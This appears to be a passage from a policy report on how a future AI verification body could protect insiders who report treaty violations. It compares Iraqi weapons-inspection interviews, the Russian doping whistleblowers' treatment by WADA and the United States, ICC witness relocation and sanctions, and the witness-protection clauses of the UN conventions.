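There is good evidence that the scientists were afraid. People who would not sit in a Baghdad hotel room without a witness were unlikely to board a UN plane while their relatives stayed at home. But the timing suggests that they were also doing what their government wanted. UNMOVIC had held no private interviews by late January, and then seven people accepted in a single week once Iraqi officials were encouraging them to attend. This makes the later interviews less reassuring than their number suggests. Blix (2003) warned in June, in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, that the regime had "continued to cast a shadow on the credibility of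 all interviews".

The resolution made Iraq's consent legally unnecessary, but it still mattered in practice. The inspectors could invite a scientist without asking Baghdad, but they could not collect his parents and cousins from several towns without the police noticing. War, the ultimate penalty for obstruction, was too severe a response to a missing exit stamp and would also have endangered the scientist's relatives.

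The late asylum offer explains why nothing happened before 10 January, but not why nothing happened in the more than nine weeks of inspections that remained, over half the total. During those weeks the inspectors were still working out the practical arrangements, and Blix had never been keen on taking scientists abroad. A permanent verification body could avoid much of this delay by agreeing on venues, visas and host states before its first inspection. In Iraq, the government that most wanted the interviews took nine weeks to promise asylum, so a body that waited for an emergency would probably do worse with governments that cared less.

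Lack of time had a similar effect, because the inspectors had only sixteen weeks to persuade frightened people to trust an institution they barely knew. Blix said that his staff could interview only "a handful" of the many people who, according to Iraq, had helped destroy biological and chemical weapons in 1991. He later told Arms Control Today's *Verifying Arms Control Agreements* that interviews would have been the most promising way forward.

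There may also have been little to reveal. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned weapons programmes, apart from a missile that exceeded the permitted range. The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which Duelfer came to head, searched the country after the invasion and reported in 2004 that it had found no weapons stockpiles. If there was no hidden arsenal, no relocation scheme could have produced someone who honestly led inspectors to it. The number of defectors is therefore a poor measure of whether such a scheme works. Squassoni knew of none from Iraq's weapons programmes during the inspections, but that could be because scientists with secrets were terrified or because the scientists had nothing to disclose.

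Scientists with no secret programme to expose could still have been useful. Iraq claimed to have destroyed its anthrax but lacked the documents to prove it, and some of the people who had taken part were on the lists it gave UNMOVIC. A scientist who described the destruction from Cyprus, with his family beside him and a home guaranteed whatever he said, would have been a better witness than anyone in Baghdad. His testimony probably would not have stopped the war, since a government that expected concealment could have assumed he was lying or had seen only part of the programme. But an AI verification body will often need this kind of evidence, because many suspicions about secret training runs will be wrong. It should therefore offer protection in return for a truthful account, even one that clears the state under suspicion.

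Iraq's government knew who its scientists were, and the inspectors would have chosen them from lists. Irena, by contrast, needs her ministry not to notice her, and an official invitation to be interviewed abroad would draw attention to her. The IAEA (2002) recognized a version of this problem when it included the exposure scientists would face by leaving Iraq in its list of matters still to settle. Inviting all eleven people who share her access would hide her, but the verification body would then have to be ready to offer refuge to eleven families, most of whom might not want to leave.

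## The Russian doping informants: one violation, two kinds of protection

The Russian doping scandal provides evidence about what happens to a family after it moves, which the Iraq inspections could not provide because no scientist left the country. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) checks whether countries and sports bodies follow the World Anti-Doping Code. Its largest case relied on insiders who exposed a scheme backed by the Russian state. Two of them, Vitaly Stepanov and Yuliya Stepanova, have spent about a decade in the United States without secure status. A third, Grigory Rodchenkov, is reportedly in the American witness protection programme.

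WADA resembles an AI verification body in some ways. Governments and the International Olympic Committee (IOC) created it in 1999 and fund it jointly, and it leaves much of the testing to national agencies and sports federations, as Weingarten explains in *US Tensions With WADA Continue Against An Olympic Backdrop* (2026). It has no police force and cannot issue visas.

### From a first meeting to a television film

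Stepanov worked in the education department of RUSADA, Russia's anti-doping agency. In 2010 he told WADA officials that coaches were doping many elite Russian athletes, including his wife, and that RUSADA was helping to hide positive tests. He says he later sent WADA hundreds of emails. In Reuters' *WADA says it did not drag its feet on Russian whistleblowers*, Olivier Niggli, then about to become WADA's director general, said the contact in 2010 consisted of a meeting in Vancouver and two emails, and that Stepanov was offering "the big picture" rather than proof. Both accounts could be right if most of the emails came after 2010.

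The proof came from Stepanova, an 800-metre runner who by her own account had doped for years. Facing a two-year ban, she secretly recorded coaches, officials and other athletes from January 2013 to November 2014 (*Yuliya Stepanova Written Statement*, 2018).

WADA could do little with this because it had no power to investigate at the time, and its rules would have required it to pass the allegations to RUSADA or the world athletics federation, the two organizations accused of protecting cheats. Niggli said WADA was reluctant to tell even its own board, because it had Russian members. The version of the draft AI treaty that gives Washington and Beijing special rights to information has the same weakness.

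WADA's chief investigator, Jack Robertson, instead told the couple to contact Hajo Seppelt, a German journalist. The family left Russia for Germany shortly before the broadcaster ARD showed Seppelt's film in December 2014. WADA gained investigative powers in January 2015, and that November a commission under its first president, Richard Pound, confirmed the couple's claims. The athletics federation then banned the Russian team.

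Testing alone probably would not have exposed the scheme, because the Moscow laboratory that analysed the samples was helping to conceal the results. In June 2016 a taskforce of the athletics federation concluded, in a note reproduced in the German press chronicle *Doping*, that "no one on the outside was able to expose" the doping culture. An AI verification body would have much the same problem if it relied on computing logs from a ministry that was cheating.

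The chronicle also records that a Russian athletics spokeswoman said the couple had made up their story because they needed foreign citizenship. Any accused government can say this about an informant who hopes to relocate, and the best answer is evidence that does not depend on the informant's word, such as Stepanova's recordings.

### The promise to "take care of everything"

The family spent roughly their first year abroad in hotels and in flats rented under an assumed name. In an interview with ARD, which Athletics Illustrated published in translation, Stepanov said they moved seven times that year.

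They first stayed in Germany, but Pound's commission and its security consultant, Five Stones Intelligence, advised them that staying was not safe. This account comes from Spencer Harris, a professor of sport management in Colorado and a close friend of the couple, in Play the Game's *Ten years of trouble for a whistleblower couple on the run* (2024). Harris says the family heard that WADA "would take care of everything" if they went to the United States. He says they entered on tourist visas and soon realized that they would have to go through the asylum system on their own.

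It is hard to establish what WADA promised. Stepanov made a similar complaint to ARD in 2025. According to a summary of it by the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI, WADA arranged the move and called the United States the safest option. But Harris is a friend, Stepanov has a grievance, and neither has published a written promise. A consultant may also have said something more generous than WADA had approved.

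WADA has neither confirmed nor denied the promise. It told Play the Game that it does not comment on individual whistleblowers or the support it gives them, because the relationship must stay confidential. It told ARD that it has no authority or influence over American asylum procedures. WADA surely lacks the authority, but that does not fully answer the complaint, because an organization that cannot grant residence can still find out, before a family travels, whether the destination country will grant it.

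Confidentiality protects WADA's sources, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether WADA treats them well, even when the sources have complained in public. An AI verification body could reduce this problem by letting an independent reviewer see its files on the people it has relocated.

WADA said in 2016 that it had given the family financial assistance, but did not say how much. The IOC at first said it was not responsible for their safety, but it later gave Stepanova a scholarship from 2016 to 2022 and repeatedly renewed a paid consultancy for her husband. It puts its total support at about $400,000, or roughly $60,000 a year for the household if most of it fell within the scholarship years. This substantial support suggests that sports organizations found money much easier to provide than legal status.

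### Pending, refused or granted

The Stepanovs applied to the asylum office in Houston on 17 November 2016, according to a letter quoted in The Inquisitor's *Stepanovs*. Travis Tygart, head of the US Anti-Doping Agency, sent the letter to the immigration service in March 2024. He wrote that the claim was still undecided after seven years and four months and would probably stay so until after 2030. The main reason was that the immigration service began to take the newest applications first in January 2018, so each new applicant has pushed the Stepanovs further back.

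Later reports contradict one another. RTVI's summary says the couple sought asylum under four administrations and were refused, but it cites no decision. It also describes them as living with refugee status, which a refusal would rule out. In March 2026 an article on the Russian site Pravda, *Призраки информаторов больше не властны*, claimed without giving a source that Stepanova had received asylum. The article called the informants traitors.

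The most likely explanation is that RTVI misreported one long wait as several refusals. The couple applied while Barack Obama was still president, and their single application then ran through Donald Trump's first term, Joe Biden's term and the start of Trump's second, which makes four administrations. Tygart's letter is also the only one of these sources to give a filing date and an office. The claim was therefore probably still pending in August 2025, and no reliable report of a decision had appeared by late 2026, about ten years after the couple applied.

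During the wait, Stepanov described a typical middle-class American life and said he had no regrets, according to RFE/RL's *Doping Whistle-Blowers Have No Plans To Return To Russia*, from December 2020. But Tygart wrote in his letter that the couple's ability to work was severely restricted and that they could not leave the country to see their families. By 2025 they feared deportation. That fear had become more realistic, as the United States deported 127 Russians that year, according to official figures in The Insider's *In Russia, you will atone for your guilt before Putin*.

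Tygart asked the immigration service to decide the case sooner, which American policy allows, but did not ask for special treatment on the merits. Harris thinks WADA and the IOC should have pressed harder for a faster decision. WADA may have tried privately. Its influence in Washington has probably declined since, because Trump signed a law permanently ending American payments to WADA over allegations that it had withheld evidence of Chinese doping. Those payments were about $3.6 million a year, or 6% of WADA's budget. An AI verification body would also have disputes with powerful member countries, some of which might be hosting people it had relocated.

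The informants still need protection, although Russia's sporting penalties have nearly ended. World Athletics, as the athletics federation is now called, stopped its special monitoring of the Russian federation in March 2026, according to Kommersant's *У атлетов выдохся допинг* (2026), but kept its sanctions over the war in Ukraine. In July the IOC cleared the way for Russian athletes to return to the Olympics, according to Maynes, Mann and Lytvynova's *The IOC clears the way for Russian athletes to return* (2026).

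### Rodchenkov's different sponsor

Grigory Rodchenkov ran the Moscow laboratory. In November 2015 Pound's commission accused him of destroying samples. He resigned and flew to Los Angeles that month with the help of Bryan Fogel, an American making a documentary about doping. In May 2016 he said publicly that he had supplied Russian athletes with banned steroids and helped swap urine samples at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Stepanova says the commission's report, which drew on her recordings, led him to speak.

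Stepanov told ARD that Rodchenkov had entered the witness protection programme and received citizenship and new documents. No official source has confirmed that he is in the programme or is a citizen. The US Marshals Service, which runs the programme, does not normally say who is in it. Rodchenkov could have become a citizen by 2025, since an immigrant can usually apply five years after becoming a permanent resident, but Stepanov may be repeating what he has heard. There is better evidence that Rodchenkov lives in hiding. At a hearing in July 2018, recorded in the U.S. Helsinki Commission's *The State of Play* (2018), Stepanova took part herself, while a lawyer, Jim Walden, appeared for Rodchenkov.

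The most plausible reason for the difference is that American prosecutors wanted Rodchenkov's evidence. Federal prosecutors in New York opened an investigation into Russian doping soon after he went public. The witness programme protects people who may testify about organized crime or other serious offences, and it can provide housing, living expenses and identity documents in a new name. The attorney general decides who enters, so a witness needs support from inside the justice system, and a letter from a sports regulator is not enough. Rodchenkov could describe from the inside how a laboratory, a ministry and a security service had worked together. The Stepanovs' recordings were mainly about athletes and coaches in Russia, and American prosecutors would have had trouble building a case on them because doping in another country was not in itself an American crime.

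That changed in 2020, when Congress passed the Rodchenkov Anti-Doping Act, which lets prosecutors pursue doping conspiracies at major international competitions even if they took place abroad. The law also protects whistleblowers, which Tygart attributes partly to the Stepanovs' experience, but it did not give the couple residence.

How Rodchenkov entered the country probably mattered less, because he and the Stepanovs all reached the United States without a government having agreed beforehand to keep them. His position was more dangerous in some respects, because Russia said it planned to seek his extradition. The Stepanovs had the support of WADA's commission, while he arrived with a film-maker and later had a capable lawyer. If the reports about him are right, he ended up with much better protection than they did, despite having less support from the monitor.

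An AI insider could face the same selection. Irena's evidence about an undeclared fourth site would be very valuable to inspectors, but a prosecutor in the host state could use it only if running that site broke the host state's law. Members of an AI agreement could make serious violations a crime wherever they happen, as Congress did with doping. Some insiders would then qualify for witness protection, but only those whose testimony a prosecutor needed. An insider whose tip led inspectors to the right building might not qualify if the inspectors found all the evidence there themselves.

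### How WADA's own records exposed Stepanova

Stepanova was hiding from the Russian state, but she wanted to run at the 2016 Olympics in Rio, so she had to remain available for drug tests. This meant regularly entering her whereabouts in ADAMS, the WADA database that testers use to find athletes.

In August 2016 WADA announced that someone had "illegally obtained" Stepanova's password and entered her ADAMS account, according to DW's *Hackers target doping whistleblower Stepanova* (2016). Her email account had also been broken into, The Sports Integrity Initiative reported. Stepanova believed the only reason anyone would want her ADAMS account was to find out exactly where she lived. The family moved again, according to The Moscow Times, and the couple had already arranged for someone to look after their son if anything happened to them. The IOC still did not let her compete in Rio, because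 of her earlier doping ban.

Nobody publicly identified the intruder at the time. In 2018 American prosecutors charged seven Russian military intelligence officers with hacking anti-doping organizations, including WADA, but the charges do not establish who opened her account.

WADA had collected the data for an ordinary purpose, and a secure reporting channel would not have protected it. An AI verification body would hold similar records, such as interview schedules, travel bookings, rent payments and school fees. A hacker who saw payments for a flat and two school places in a small town could work out where an insider was living without reading the confidential file. The protection unit would need its own payment and booking systems, and would have to keep protected people out of routine databases even when that was inconvenient. For Stepanova, this might have meant telephoning her location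 to one trusted testing official.

### What WADA built afterwards

WADA adopted a whistleblower policy in 2016 and opened Speak Up, a secure online platform for reports, the following year. In 2018 it created a confidential information unit, which gathers intelligence and manages sources. In 2022 it replaced the whistleblower policy with one on confidential sources, which sets out how WADA assesses information and works with informants. WADA counts about 150 tips a year through Speak Up and calls the platform a great success, but the number of tips is not a measure of how many were accurate or how many of the people who sent them needed protection.

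This is a real improvement on 2010. Stepanov would now find trained staff, a secure channel and an organization able to investigate what he told it. But these reforms mostly cover contact and assessment and do not provide a host state. WADA has been fairly open about this. In February 2018 Niggli said that sources should in most cases remain anonymous. Grohmann's *Whistleblowers should not go public, says WADA* reports him adding that once someone goes public, neither WADA nor any other organization can protect them, because "only law enforcement has those capabilities".

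Niggli was right about law enforcement, but his advice fits the Stepanovs' case badly. They went to a journalist because WADA's own investigator had sent them to one. Anonymity would also have been hard to preserve, since the people Stepanova had recorded would have recognized the conversations. A policy that depends on secrecy needs to provide for sources whose evidence identifies them.

It was also unclear who in sport would make that provision. In a study commissioned by WADA, *Blowing the whistle on doping in sport through evidence-informed policy making*, Erickson, Backhouse and Patterson (2019) counted reporting platforms at 26 of 35 international sports federations and 24 of 141 national anti-doping organizations, but found no clear indication of who was ultimately responsible for protecting or compensating whistleblowers. Most of the athletes and coaches they surveyed in the United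 States and Britain did not know about WADA's programme.

### How much two cases can support

The violation, the home state and the host state were the same, and the informants came forward within about two years of each other, so none of these can easily explain why their treatment differed. Prosecutors' interest in Rodchenkov is the best explanation available. But he was also more senior, knew more about the state's role and had a different lawyer, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of prosecutors' interest. The details of his protection are also secret.

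These cases are also unusual because everyone involved became famous. At 150 tips a year, Speak Up had received about a thousand by 2024, nearly all from people the public has never heard of. Some of them may have been in danger and stayed safe because WADA kept their identities secret. The Stepanovs' experience is therefore poor evidence of how often a monitor fails its sources.

The case is better evidence of one particular risk, which a single family is enough to show. An international body can encourage people to gather evidence, benefit greatly from it, advise them to change countries and pay some of their bills, and they can still have no secure residence ten years later. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because WADA could not grant asylum and the immigration service had no duty to put WADA's sources ahead of anyone else. A written commitment from the United States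 before the family left Germany would have addressed this risk directly, but by the time they applied, they had already given WADA most of what it needed.

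## The International Criminal Court: its own protection unit and borrowed territory

The Stepanovs moved before any government had agreed to keep them. The International Criminal Court (ICC) seeks a state's agreement before it moves a witness. The Court sits in The Hague, has 125 member states, and tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Many of its witnesses testify against commanders or politicians whose supporters live in the same towns as the witnesses. Like WADA, the Court has no territory and cannot grant anyone residence, but it has a protection unit and agreements with states that are willing to consider taking people. This arrangement combines two of the designs open to an AI verification body, because the Court's own staff assess threats and look after people while states supply territory and legal status.

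The Rome Statute, the Court's founding treaty, makes the Court responsible for the safety and well-being of victims and witnesses. The Victims and Witnesses Section of the Registry, the Court's administration, does this work. The Registrar, who heads the Registry, may negotiate relocation arrangements with states. *Cooperation agreements* (2023), an ICC booklet meant to persuade more states to sign, explains how these arrangements work.

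### One referral, from request to hand-over

Suppose a militia commander's driver has agreed to testify about where he took the commander on the day of a massacre. Someone has fired shots at the driver's house, and the prosecutors ask the Registry to protect him. In 2008 the Court's appeals judges ruled that prosecutors may not relocate a witness on their own initiative, either before the Registry's protection unit has decided or after it has refused.

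Without this rule, a prosecutor would be tempted to move the most useful witness instead of the one in most danger, and the defence could argue that a new life abroad was a reward for the testimony. An AI verification body would have similar reasons to keep its inspectors out of the decision on whether Irena's family moves.

The Section then assesses how serious and urgent the threat is. Relocation is a last resort, and the Section must first consider milder measures, such as hiding the driver's name from the public or moving him within his own country. The Court expects to relocate very few people abroad.

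If less drastic measures are not enough, the Section looks for a host state and sends it a request about this man with all the relevant information it has, including any crimes he may have committed. The Court acknowledges that witnesses with criminal pasts can be essential. The state then decides, and it may refuse even if it has signed a relocation agreement, because the agreement sets out how it would receive people but does not oblige it to accept anyone.

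The driver may need to leave before a permanent home is ready. Another state can then take him for an agreed period while the Court looks for one. His wife and children would normally go with him, because the Court tries to keep the nuclear family together. A brother who lives separately would have to show that the testimony had put him in danger too. This group is much smaller than the extended families that worried officials during the Iraq inspections, when one scientist might have needed 42 visas. A ministry can approve a small family more easily, but the relatives who stay behind can still be pressured.

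The Court considers it essential that the host state let the family live there lawfully, whether the stay is temporary or permanent. If the stay is permanent, the Court also requires that the family receive at least what refugees receive under the 1951 Refugee Convention. The host does not need a witness protection programme, because distance from the threat can be enough protection. The Section prepares the family to support itself and remains available if problems arise. The Court reports that most families have integrated well and that the occasional difficulties have mainly concerned family law, where the customs of the family and the host state differed sharply. The Court has an interest in giving a favourable account, and outsiders can hardly check it.

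The Court hands the family over to the host state gradually. The host becomes responsible for their ordinary life, while the Court can go on reassessing the threat and will share its assessment if the host asks. But relocation agreements normally let the host end its services, after which an agreed procedure governs the family's "safe removal" from the country. A permanent relocation therefore has no fixed end date, but it doesn't give the family a right to stay for life. The driver could have to move again years after the trial, when the Court has less need of him and other states have less reason to help. An AI insider should probably ask for residence that survives the end of the arrangement.

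### Twenty-four agreements and ten requests

A state can help the Court relocate witnesses through a standing agreement or case by case. A standing agreement settles the general terms in advance, so when a request arrives, the Court and the state only need to discuss the individual family. In a one-off arrangement, they work through the state's concerns about the witness after the request arrives, and the state does not have to sign a general agreement. One-off arrangements suit governments that want to help once without appearing to invite more requests, but the negotiation takes place while the witness is already in danger.

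The latest count, in the ICC's *Report of the Court on Cooperation* (2024), is 24 standing agreements, which is up from 22 in the booklet but had not risen since the previous annual report. About one member state in five had signed an agreement, and some of these states had never taken a witness. The Court asked them to accept "even only one family per year" and reported that the Registry was spending significant resources on finding one-off solutions.

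The shortage of places probably reflects states' reluctance more than the number of witnesses. In the year to September 2024, the Registry's headquarters sent 412 requests for cooperation, only ten of which concerned witness protection. If every signatory took one family a year, there would be 24 places. The comparison is rough, because one request may cover several people, the Court may approach several states about the same family, and some protection requests may not involve relocation.

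The same report puts the average wait for a reply at 36 days, but this covers every kind of request from headquarters, including requests from defence lawyers, and leaves out requests that were still unanswered. A family whose relocation request no state had answered would not raise the average, however long it had waited.

The Court never names the states that cooperate with it on relocation, though a state may announce that it has signed an agreement. This secrecy protects families, since a list of 24 countries would narrow a pursuer's search. It also lets a state take credit for signing and never receive anyone, without the public finding out. An AI verification body could reduce this problem by publishing the total number of families placed each year without naming the hosts. Even a total could be revealing if only two or three people had reported on the same country, so the body might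 have to publish one figure covering several years.

### When no state agrees

The Court also has to find somewhere for the defendants it releases, and states are far less willing to take them than to take witnesses. In 2023 only Argentina had signed an agreement to receive released people, and only Argentina and Belgium had agreed to host defendants freed while their cases continue. The ICC warns that a person no state will take may in practice remain a prisoner after the judges have ordered his release.

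Maxime Mokom, a militia leader from the Central African Republic, became such a case when prosecutors dropped the charges against him in October 2023. The judges refused his government's extradition request in January 2024 and decided that he would come under the sole jurisdiction of the Netherlands from 8 February, according to the ICC's *Report on activities and programme performance of the International Criminal Court* (2025). The Netherlands was responsible for him because the Court's headquarters are there, not because it had chosen him.

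Witnesses have ended up in the same position. In 2011 three Congolese prisoners whom the Court had brought to The Hague to testify asked the Netherlands for asylum because their testimony had implicated Congo's president. Congo is a member of the Court, and the Court had agreed to send them back. They spent about three years in the Court's detention centre while the Dutch authorities considered their claims. The Netherlands rejected the claims and returned the men in July 2014.

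An AI verification body would face this problem with anyone who reached its headquarters and asked for help. The country where it was based would become their host by default, willingly or not, and would probably resent this if nobody had warned it. The body could negotiate this before choosing a location. In the headquarters agreement, the country might promise refuge for a set period, during which other members would have to find the insider and any family a home.

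### Donors who pay so that others can host

Some states are willing to take in a family but cannot afford to. The Registrar set up the Special Fund for Relocations in April 2010 to offer these states cost-neutral arrangements, in which the Court uses donations to pay the family's costs. The fund can also give families a wider choice of countries, including some whose language they already speak.

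The ICC's *Regulations of the Special Fund for Relocations* (2015) allow the fund to pay for housing, medical care, clothing, language lessons, job training, the cost of setting up a home, and other direct expenses that the Registrar approves. The fund does not cover the salaries of people who provide services in the host state. A government that assigns two police officers and a social worker to a family would have to pay them itself, so the arrangement is not fully cost-neutral for the host state. The fund may, however, pay for projects that train or equip a host state's protection services.

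States outside the Court can donate money or host relocated people, and international organizations and other bodies can also donate. A donor may say which country it would like its money to support, but the Registrar decides. The donor can ask how the Court used its contribution, though confidentiality may limit the answer. The Court's internal and external auditors check the accounts, and a donor cannot insist on its own audit. A government can thus pay for a relocation without learning where the family lives, which would be useful to an AI verification body whose richest donors might include the insider's home state.

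The Court replaced these rules in 2023, partly to allow more flexible spending on direct relocation costs. The fund held €2,129,191 at the end of 2024, according to the *Report of the Audit Committee on its Twenty-Second Session* (2025) from the ICC Assembly of States Parties, the governing body made up of member states. The Court's internal auditors had just examined how it runs the fund and made seven recommendations, all of which they classed as medium risk.

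The balance is small. It could support about seven families for five years at the rate of the IOC's support for the Stepanovs, roughly $60,000 a year. Living costs would usually be lower in the countries the fund is meant for, so it might support twice as many. But the balance excludes money already spent and what host states and the Court's regular budget pay, so it gives little idea of the total cost of relocation.

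Contributions are voluntary and irregular. Ireland signed an agreement to contribute in December 2022, as Diplomat Magazine's *ICC and Ireland sign a Memorandum of Understanding on voluntary contributions* records, and another in May 2024. The ICC (2024) said the second donation would help relocate "several witnesses and their family members", but did not give the amount. Irregular donations suit one-off expenses such as furniture or a language course, but an AI body would also need some guaranteed income to promise a family ten years of rent.

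### The sanctions of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the Court itself. It had already sanctioned 17 people, including judges and prosecutors, under the same executive order. The United States is not a member of the Court and objects to its investigations of Americans and Israelis, including its arrest warrant for Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Secretary of State Marco Rubio threatened to dismantle the Court "piece by piece" if allied governments did not rein it in, according to ETV Bharat's *US Hits International Criminal Court With Sweeping Sanctions* (2026).

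The sanctions freeze any property of the Court that is in the United States or held by Americans. They also forbid Americans to provide the Court with money, goods or services, or to receive any from it, without a licence. The National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* describes four general licences that the US Treasury issued on the same day. The broadest allows the transactions needed to keep the Court running or to wind up dealings with it, including members' contributions, salaries, rent, insurance and medical services. It expires just after midnight on 7 April 2027. The other three, which have no stated end date, cover telecommunications and software, staff pensions, and the care of nine named detainees, including the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte.

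The main licence could change before April, which gives the United States leverage over the Court's members through the money that keeps the Court running. In a statement reproduced in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026), the State Department said it was giving member states time to address American concerns, and that the licence "can be adjusted" depending on whether they succeed.

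Little had improved by early December. The Court's president, Tomoko Akane, had to address the UN General Assembly by video because of the sanctions, according to the Associated Press' *ICC president hits back at Trump administration penalties in remote UN address* (2026). The member states were holding their last regular session before the licence expires, in The Hague. The European Union can by law forbid European companies to obey foreign sanctions, but it had not done so in this case, as Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From 'Financial Strangulation' by Trump* reported on 2 December. Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights wanted the Court to have an account at the European Central Bank, which would be less exposed to American pressure than a commercial bank. Human Rights Watch (2026) and three other organizations had sued in August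 to have the underlying sanctions regime struck down.

### How the sanctions could reach a relocated family

Neither Human Rights Watch nor the National Law Review reports any harm to relocated witnesses, so the danger to them is an inference from how the sanctions work. Payments are the most obvious weak point. Suppose the driver's family lives in a country that could not afford to take them, so the Special Fund pays their rent. If the Court sends dollars, the transfer will probably pass through an American bank. If it sends euros, a European or African bank may still refuse the transfer, because foreign banks risk losing access to the American financial system. The main licence probably permits such payments until April, since it covers agreements involving the Court, but a cautious bank may not rely on that.

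A bank willing to help may ask who is receiving the money and why. The protection unit cannot answer without revealing that the family is under protection. It could use cash or an intermediary, but these leave weaker records and raise more concerns for auditors. Sanctions could therefore force the unit to choose between paying a family late and telling more people where it lives.

Families in poorer host states are more exposed than others. A rich host can pay a family's allowance from its own budget, so the money never passes through the Court's accounts. The cost-neutral arrangement lets poorer states take part, but it also makes the family depend on the Court's ability to send money. If the main licence lapses in April and nothing replaces it, the licence for detainees will still allow Americans to supply Mr Duterte's medical care, but none of the four licences is specifically for protected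 witnesses.

Software is a smaller risk in the short term, because the licence covering it has no end date. But it does not cover services to the officials the United States has sanctioned individually, and a supplier may decide that a small customer is not worth the legal trouble. The Court had spent months moving its office computers from Microsoft to open-source programs. A protection unit that lost its case files or secure messaging, even for a week, might miss an urgent call from a family.

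The family's legal status is much safer. The host state granted their residence under its own law, and the United States cannot cancel it by freezing a bank account. A family that already lives on its own wages might notice very little. The sanctions would mainly hurt people who still depend on the Court's money and people who have not yet moved. Governments that rely on American protection may also be less willing to sign new agreements with the Court. Secrecy helps with this, since the United States cannot easily press a host state it has not identified.

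The United States and China could both put the same kind of pressure on an AI verification body. The body could pay each host state several years of a family's support in advance, so that the host could keep paying the rent if the body's funds were frozen. This would tie up a lot of money, and the body would have to trust the host to spend it properly. It could also open accounts with public banks in several countries before it needed them. The Court is looking for such a bank while the main licence is already running out.

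### Witnesses, sources and the home state

The Court protects people whose testimony it needs at a trial. The defendant usually learns who they are before they testify, because he has a right to challenge them. An AI verification body would not normally need to reveal Irena's identity. It could use what she knows to choose where to inspect, then rely on what the inspectors found. If its sources' identities stayed secret, it might need to relocate a smaller share of them.

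In other ways sources are harder to protect. The Court can predict from a trial's timetable when the danger to a witness is likely to rise, but a source's government may begin hunting for her at any time after an inspection. Judges can settle disagreements about a witness's protection, whereas a source whom the body turned away would have nobody to appeal to unless the agreement created a reviewer. The Court's staff may help only people who are in danger because of their involvement with it. The draft AI treaty has the same limit, because it protects people only after they report.

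The Court's members have a general duty to cooperate with it, including on protecting witnesses, but they can still refuse to take in a family. Even firmer duties, such as arresting suspects, have brought limited results. In the year to September 2024 the Registry sent 261 requests for arrest and surrender and no state arrested anyone, although many of the requests went to countries that the suspects might never visit. The draft AI treaty's promise that its members "shall offer asylum" is stronger on paper than anything the Court has for relocation. The Court's experience suggests that the promise would work better if each member also agreed to take a set number of families, perhaps the one a year that the Registry has been asking for.

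The Court can also lose members. During its latest reporting year, six states gave notice that they were leaving, according to Yeni Safak's *ICC chief says US sanctions seek to 'obstruct course of justice'*. The Special Fund can still pay for a relocation to a state that has left, because the fund is open to non-members. An AI body should also be able to fund relocations to non-member states, since some of the safest places for an insider may be outside the agreement.

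The Court sometimes has to protect people from its own member states. Kenya is a member, and in October 2024 two Kenyans whom the Court accuses of trying to corrupt prosecution witnesses were still at large, one of them since 2013. The government of a country under investigation can sit in the Assembly, which approves the Court's budget and reads its auditors' reports. Its representatives do not learn where the witnesses live, because the Court does not tell its members which states are hosting them.

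A protection unit for AI insiders would need at least as much independence. One version of the draft AI treaty would prevent this, because its duty to share everything with the United States and China would cover a relocated engineer's new address. Good staff, 24 host states and ample funding could not make up for that. The agreement would have to exempt the unit's files from every member's right to information. It would probably also have to guarantee the unit's budget for several years, so that an insider's home state on the governing council could not retaliate by cutting its funding.

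## What the UN crime and corruption conventions require of states

The ICC has to persuade governments one at a time to take in its witnesses, but nearly every state has already joined two UN treaties that deal with moving witnesses between countries: the 2000 Convention against Transnational Organized Crime and the 2003 Convention against Corruption. A third treaty, on cybercrime, opened for signature in October 2025. None of the three obliges states to admit people who expose wrongdoing, so an AI agreement cannot copy such an obligation from them. The cybercrime treaty comes closest to covering someone like Irena, the engineer who found the undeclared fourth site.

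### What the clauses contain

Article 24 of the organized crime convention, as published by UNODC (the UN Office on Drugs and Crime), covers witnesses who testify in criminal proceedings. Each state "shall take appropriate measures within its means" to protect them and, "as appropriate", their relatives and others close to them from retaliation and intimidation. These measures "may include" physical protection, relocation, secrecy about who the witnesses are and where they live, and testimony by video link. States also "shall consider entering into agreements or arrangements with other States" for relocation.

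Article 32 of the UN Convention against Corruption repeats most of the witness protection duty in Article 24 of the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime. It adds experts who testify and drops the words "in criminal proceedings", so it could probably also protect someone who testifies in a civil case about a bribe.

Article 33 of the same convention covers people who report corruption, and it is much weaker. Each state "shall consider incorporating into its domestic legal system appropriate measures" against "any unjustified treatment" of a person who reports in good faith and on reasonable grounds to the competent authorities. Unjustified treatment could include dismissal as well as violence, but the article does not mention relatives, secrecy or relocation.

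| Clause | Who it covers | Duty to protect | Duty on relocation abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organized crime convention, Article 24 | Witnesses who testify in criminal proceedings | "shall take" measures | "shall consider" agreements |
| Corruption convention, Article 32 | Witnesses and experts who testify | "shall take" measures | "shall consider" agreements |
| Corruption convention, Article 33 | People who report to the competent authorities | "shall consider" measures | none |
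| Cybercrime convention, Article 33 | Witnesses who testify, give information or otherwise cooperate with investigators | "shall take" measures | "shall consider" agreements |

### How much the verbs oblige

Gallo, in a paper for a UN crime-prevention institute in Japan, sorts the corruption convention's provisions into mandatory ones, measures that states must consider or endeavour to adopt, and optional ones. The provision on witness protection uses the mandatory wording "shall take", so a state that offered its witnesses no protection at all would be in breach.

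The conventions require states to take "appropriate measures" to protect witnesses, but each state chooses its own measures, and relocation is only something they "may include". A government could give a witness a police patrol and a video link, never move anyone, and plausibly claim to have complied. The phrase "within its means" allows a poor state to do less than a rich one, but every state must still do something.

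Where the conventions say that states "shall consider" relocation agreements, states must think about signing them but don't have to sign. A justice ministry would comply if it asked its lawyers about such agreements, read their memo and decided against signing because of the cost. Under UNODC's legislative guide to the corruption convention, states are expected to make a genuine effort to see whether a measure would fit their legal system, so a government that never looked at the question would be in breach. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a government had considered the agreements and rejected them or had never considered them.

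### Why a person who only reports can lose out

Suppose an accountant tells the police about a bribe, and her tip leads them to bank records that prove the case without her appearing in court. Article 32 of the UN Convention against Corruption protects witnesses "who give testimony". She gave none, so her claim would rest on Article 33, which only requires her government to consider protecting her.

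Keeping her out of court may well have been the best way to keep her safe, because the defendant never learned her name. But it also weakened her legal claim to protection if he learns it later. Insiders who report to a verification body would routinely have this problem, because the body would seldom need them to testify.
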